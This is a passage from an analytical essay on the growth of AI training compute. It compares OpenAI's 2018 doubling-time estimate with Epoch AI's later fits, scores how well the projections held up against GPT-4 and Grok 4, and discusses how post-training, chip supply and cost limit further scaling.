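In the paper's version of this table, leaving out the two AlphaGo systems raises the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because some later models set records only when AlphaGo Zero is excluded. The upper end of the last interval is printed as 7.1 months, which is a misprint because it is lower than the estimate itself. The slopes printed beside it imply an upper end between 10 and 14 months. The paper's text also gives a doubling time of one year with the AlphaGo systems included, while the table gives 8.5 months. The table is more likely to be right, because its trend line rises about 250-fold in six years, which is eight doublings, or about one every nine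 months.

Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, record training compute grew about as fast after 2016 as before, though there are too few models to rule out a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) fits a trend to more data and still shows a slowdown around 2018 without the two systems, though they "single-handedly warp the trend" when included. Its estimate of growth in the largest models' compute after 2018 is 3.3 times a year with the two systems and 4.2 times without them.

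Their removal leaves one piece of evidence for a separate large-scale trend, a gap between two fitted lines, but later data have closed most of that gap. The line for the records ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP in 2016, and the next line starts more than 300 times higher. Epoch AI's current database shows that the language model SNM-skip had already used 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP in December 2014. AlphaGo Fan, the system that opened the large-scale era in late 2015, used 3.8 × 10^20, only about a quarter more.

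The estimates for the AlphaGo systems in the same database have also fallen. AlphaGo Zero is now listed at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure, and AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20, less than 1/300. The new estimates probably leave out the computation used to play the games from which these programs learned. AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move in those games, while learning from the resulting position takes only about as much computation as three runs. Leaving out the games would therefore reduce the total by a factor of a few hundred, which is roughly the change in the figures.

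Whether to include those games is a matter of definition. DeepMind's chips did perform the operations, and the programs could not have learned without the games. But OpenAI's headline result depends heavily on whether they are included. On the current figures, the largest training run of OpenAI's period was Google's 2016 translation system, which used about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, not 300,000. That gives an average doubling time of 4.6 months between September 2012 and December 2017. Even this relies on an estimate for the translation system that is close to OpenAI's own, which was partly a guess.

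### Possible causes of a slowdown

Sevilla and colleagues did not know how much of the slower growth among large-scale models was real, but they suggested four possible causes:

- **Chip shortages.** Demand for computers during the pandemic, bad weather and trade disputes made chips scarce between 2020 and 2022. In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price.
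- **Engineering difficulty.** Splitting the largest models across many processors took specialised teams, and mistakes were expensive. OpenAI found after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and could not afford to train it again.
- **Limited budgets.** Google's T5 language project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, although it was far from the largest run of its time. Companies might not be able to keep multiplying such sums.
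- **Secrecy.** Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The shortage came too late to explain why the record barely moved in 2018 and 2019. Engineering difficulties and cost, the obstacles Lohn and Musser had identified, fit the timing better. If developers kept large training runs secret, the slowdown was partly an illusion, and a dataset built from publications cannot rule that out.

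### What the dataset leaves out

The dataset over-represents systems described in English-language academic papers, and commercial systems are harder to include because their developers publish less. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample to contain more low-compute, little-cited models. If these were spread evenly over time, they would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But low-compute models from recent years are easier to find than those from decades ago, so adding more of them would make growth before 2010 look slightly slower. For recent years, they expected a larger sample to show a somewhat shorter doubling time, because compute seemed to be growing more slowly for the largest and most cited models than for the rest.

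Errors in individual estimates are a smaller problem. The authors expected most estimates to be accurate within a factor of two, although Epoch AI now uses wider margins, from a factor of 3 for well-documented models to about 31 for the most speculative ones. Training compute has grown by a factor of tens of millions since 2010, so an error of a factor of 3 is still small by comparison.

Counting only the final training run is harder to correct for. Leaving out earlier experiments would not affect the doubling time if they always took the same share of a project's compute, but if that share rose as models became more expensive, total compute per model grew faster than these fits show.

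## Growth since 2022, and how the 2018 trend line has fared

Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis in May 2024. By then Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. Training compute still doubled about every six months:

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 |
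| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 |
| Frontier, with them | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 |

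For notable models released after February 2022, compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. OpenAI's 2018 rate of 11.5 times a year falls just inside that interval, so the two additional years of data could not rule it out on their own. The evidence against it comes from the longer record.

Training compute for notable language models grew almost as fast as for the systems on OpenAI's chart, probably for a similar reason. Language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, so a trend line through all of them reflects this catching up as well as the growth of the largest systems. OpenAI's GPT models follow this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute doubled every 1.3 months between GPT-1 and GPT-2, every 2.1 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and every 5.5 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

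### The running top ten

Here, a frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This definition replaced the "large-scale" category of 2022. The threshold for that category depended on the small models in the database as well as the large ones, so adding many small models could change which large ones qualified. Adding small models doesn't change the top ten, and an outlier like AlphaGo Zero takes up only one place.

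The choice of rule makes a large difference. The old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010 when applied to the 2024 data, while the top-ten rule gives 5.3. Every cut-off from five to twenty gives between 5.1 and 5.5, so the exact number matters little.

### The slowdown around 2018

For each of those cut-offs, a line with a break fits the frontier models better than a straight line. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the best-fitting line changes slope in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. A line that can also jump at the break fits almost as well and gives later growth of 4.8 times a year, not far below the 5.3 times a year for the whole period. Part of the slowdown may therefore be a single drop, like the one at the end of 2017 in Sevilla and colleagues' data.

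Epoch AI offers one explanation, without much confidence. Until about 2018, most experiments used much less compute than developers could get. Once developers saw that bigger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. In its 2018 post, OpenAI noted that companies owned far more chips than they used for training, which supports the first half of this explanation.

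*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had already found a slowdown in Epoch AI's data. Lohn kept only the models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record-holder, then compared how well a straight line and a bent line fit them. The bent line was better by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. His selection rule is more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten rule, because one very large training run enters the sample and also raises the compute threshold for every later model.

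Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s, and nobody is known to have done so. He also suspected that diminishing returns were making companies reluctant to spend more. He calculated that increasing a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise a model's success rate on a set of programming problems from 64% to only 74%. This suspicion has proved less accurate than his first prediction. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was trained with about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier. That is a doubling every six months.

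### What the current figure rests on

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The figure covers the five largest language models at any time. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

The data behind the figure seem to be about a year older than the dashboard. The dashboard gives total growth since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold. At 5 times a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, which would end in autumn 2025. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates also stops in September 2025, and the 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

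Only three models on that list exceed 10^26 FLOP: Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26. The next largest, a Llama model that Meta had only previewed, used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4.5. The recent end of the trend therefore depends heavily on xAI's two Grok models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, compute doubled every 6.1 months. Another Epoch AI table lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would lengthen that doubling time to 7.4 months.

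Such disagreements are common because developers now disclose so little. When Epoch AI lacks details of a model's size or hardware, it often estimates the model's compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to performance on each test, using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, since better algorithms achieve the same scores with less. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer.

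The only disclosure for 2026 gives an upper limit. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit includes all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

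If compute had kept doubling every 5.2 months after Grok 4, the largest model of December 2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 50 times as much as most of the year's Claude models. A company may have trained a model that large without disclosing it. But Epoch AI also projected, by extrapolation, about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and that now looks too high if most of other developers' models stayed below that level, as most of Anthropic's did.

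### Scoring the trend lines

Each entry below uses a doubling time to project one system's compute to the release dates of GPT-4 and Grok 4. The doubling times are OpenAI's 3.4 months and the 2022 paper's 5.7 months for all models since 2012 and 9.9 months for the large-scale ones.

| Starting point | Doubling time (months) | GPT-4, March 2023 (estimate: 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (estimate: 5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
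|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 (1.6 × 10^23) | 3.4 | 9 × 10^28 (4,200× too high) | 2.6 × 10^31 (50,000× too high) |
| | 5.7 | 4.3 × 10^26 (20× too high) | 1.3 × 10^28 (25× too high) |
| | 9.9 | 1.5 × 10^25 (1.4× too low) | 1.1 × 10^26 (5× too low) |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (3.1 × 10^23) | 3.4 | 2.9 × 10^26 (14× too high) | 8.5 × 10^28 (170× too high) |
| | 5.7 | 1.8 × 10^25 (1.1× too low) | 5.4 × 10^26 (1.1× too high) |
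| | 9.9 | 3.2 × 10^24 (7× too low) | 2.3 × 10^25 (22× too low) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 (8.6 × 10^23) | 3.4 | 2.8 × 10^25 (1.3× too high) | 8.1 × 10^27 (16× too high) |
| | 5.7 | 6.9 × 10^24 (3× too low) | 2 × 10^26 (2.5× too low) |
| | 9.9 | 2.8 × 10^24 (7× too low) | 2 × 10^25 (25× too low) |

By 2025 the 3.4-month line was far too high from every starting point. The line starting from AlphaGo Zero, which best represents the 2018 analysis, was already 4,200 times too high when GPT-4 came out, three months before Brockman's five years were up. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. At the same price per operation, a run as large as the line projected for July 2025 would have cost about $25 trillion, most of a year's US GDP.

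AlphaGo Zero's training compute is disputed. Even if the 2018 trend line starts from the 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP listed for it in Epoch AI's current database, the line is 17 times too high for GPT-4 and about 200 times too high for Grok 4.

A projection's starting point can matter as much as its doubling time. AlphaGo Zero used about half as much compute as GPT-3 but 31 months earlier, so at 5.7 months per doubling, a projection from AlphaGo Zero is 23 times higher than one from GPT-3. The 2022 paper's overall rate was much more accurate than its large-scale rate when projected from GPT-3 or Megatron-Turing NLG, but the large-scale rate was more accurate from AlphaGo Zero, because only slow growth can connect such an early and unusually large run to the models that followed.

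The near-perfect result from GPT-3 is partly due to hindsight. Megatron-Turing NLG is a fairer starting point because it appeared four months before the 2022 paper. From there, the overall rate gave a projection that was too low by a factor of about three. The 3.4-month rate came closest over the 17 months to GPT-4, but it was off by a factor of 16 over 45 months.

In 2024, Epoch AI tested how well growth from GPT-3 predicted GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 4 or 5 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release, just below and just above the estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI had derived those rates partly from GPT-4. Its fits to data from before GPT-3 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster in 2020 could have got GPT-4's scale about right, but the top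 of the range would have been nearly nine times the bottom.

### GPT-5 and the trouble with counting one run

Language model training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training covers everything after that, including teaching the model to follow instructions and, since 2024, reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving problems through long chains of reasoning. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so total training compute was close to the pre-training figure.

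Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that reasoning methods improved performance so much that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same result. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training matches the earlier result of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was therefore probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if OpenAI had kept to its usual hundredfold jump between generations.

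OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because post-training needs many experiments and specially made data, and both are harder to manage with a bigger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

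Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require much larger total budgets. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 in 2026, but Epoch AI's list of estimates ends before then, so the prediction is still untested.

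The largest models are no longer reliably the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The trend was therefore a misleading guide to how fast the best systems were growing. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different measure, pre-training loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it too misses the training stage that changed most.

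A measure based on final training runs also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At Grok 4's price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for running models for customers, but a measure based only on final runs still covers very little of what a developer now does with its chips.

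Synthetic data also makes it less clear what to count as training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. A similar question applies to the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

### What drives the growth, and what may slow it

Epoch AI divided the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplied together, the three factors give 3.6 a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the three. OpenAI had also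 attributed the growth mainly to using more chips at once.

Longer training runs cannot add to compute growth indefinitely. Chips and algorithms improve while a model trains, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach that limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, a doubling every six and a half months. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

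Chip supply sets a looser limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that this "cannot go on indefinitely".

Much larger runs are still possible. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of its peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, which is roughly the trend's value for the end of 2026.

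Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and describes current trends as likely to continue through 2030. At that rate, a run that cost $490 million in mid-2025 would cost about $21 billion in mid-2028, just over Carey's ceiling for a company, and about $260 billion in mid-2030, above his ceiling for the US government. But his ceiling for a company may have been too low, since Anthropic is already spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute for all purposes.
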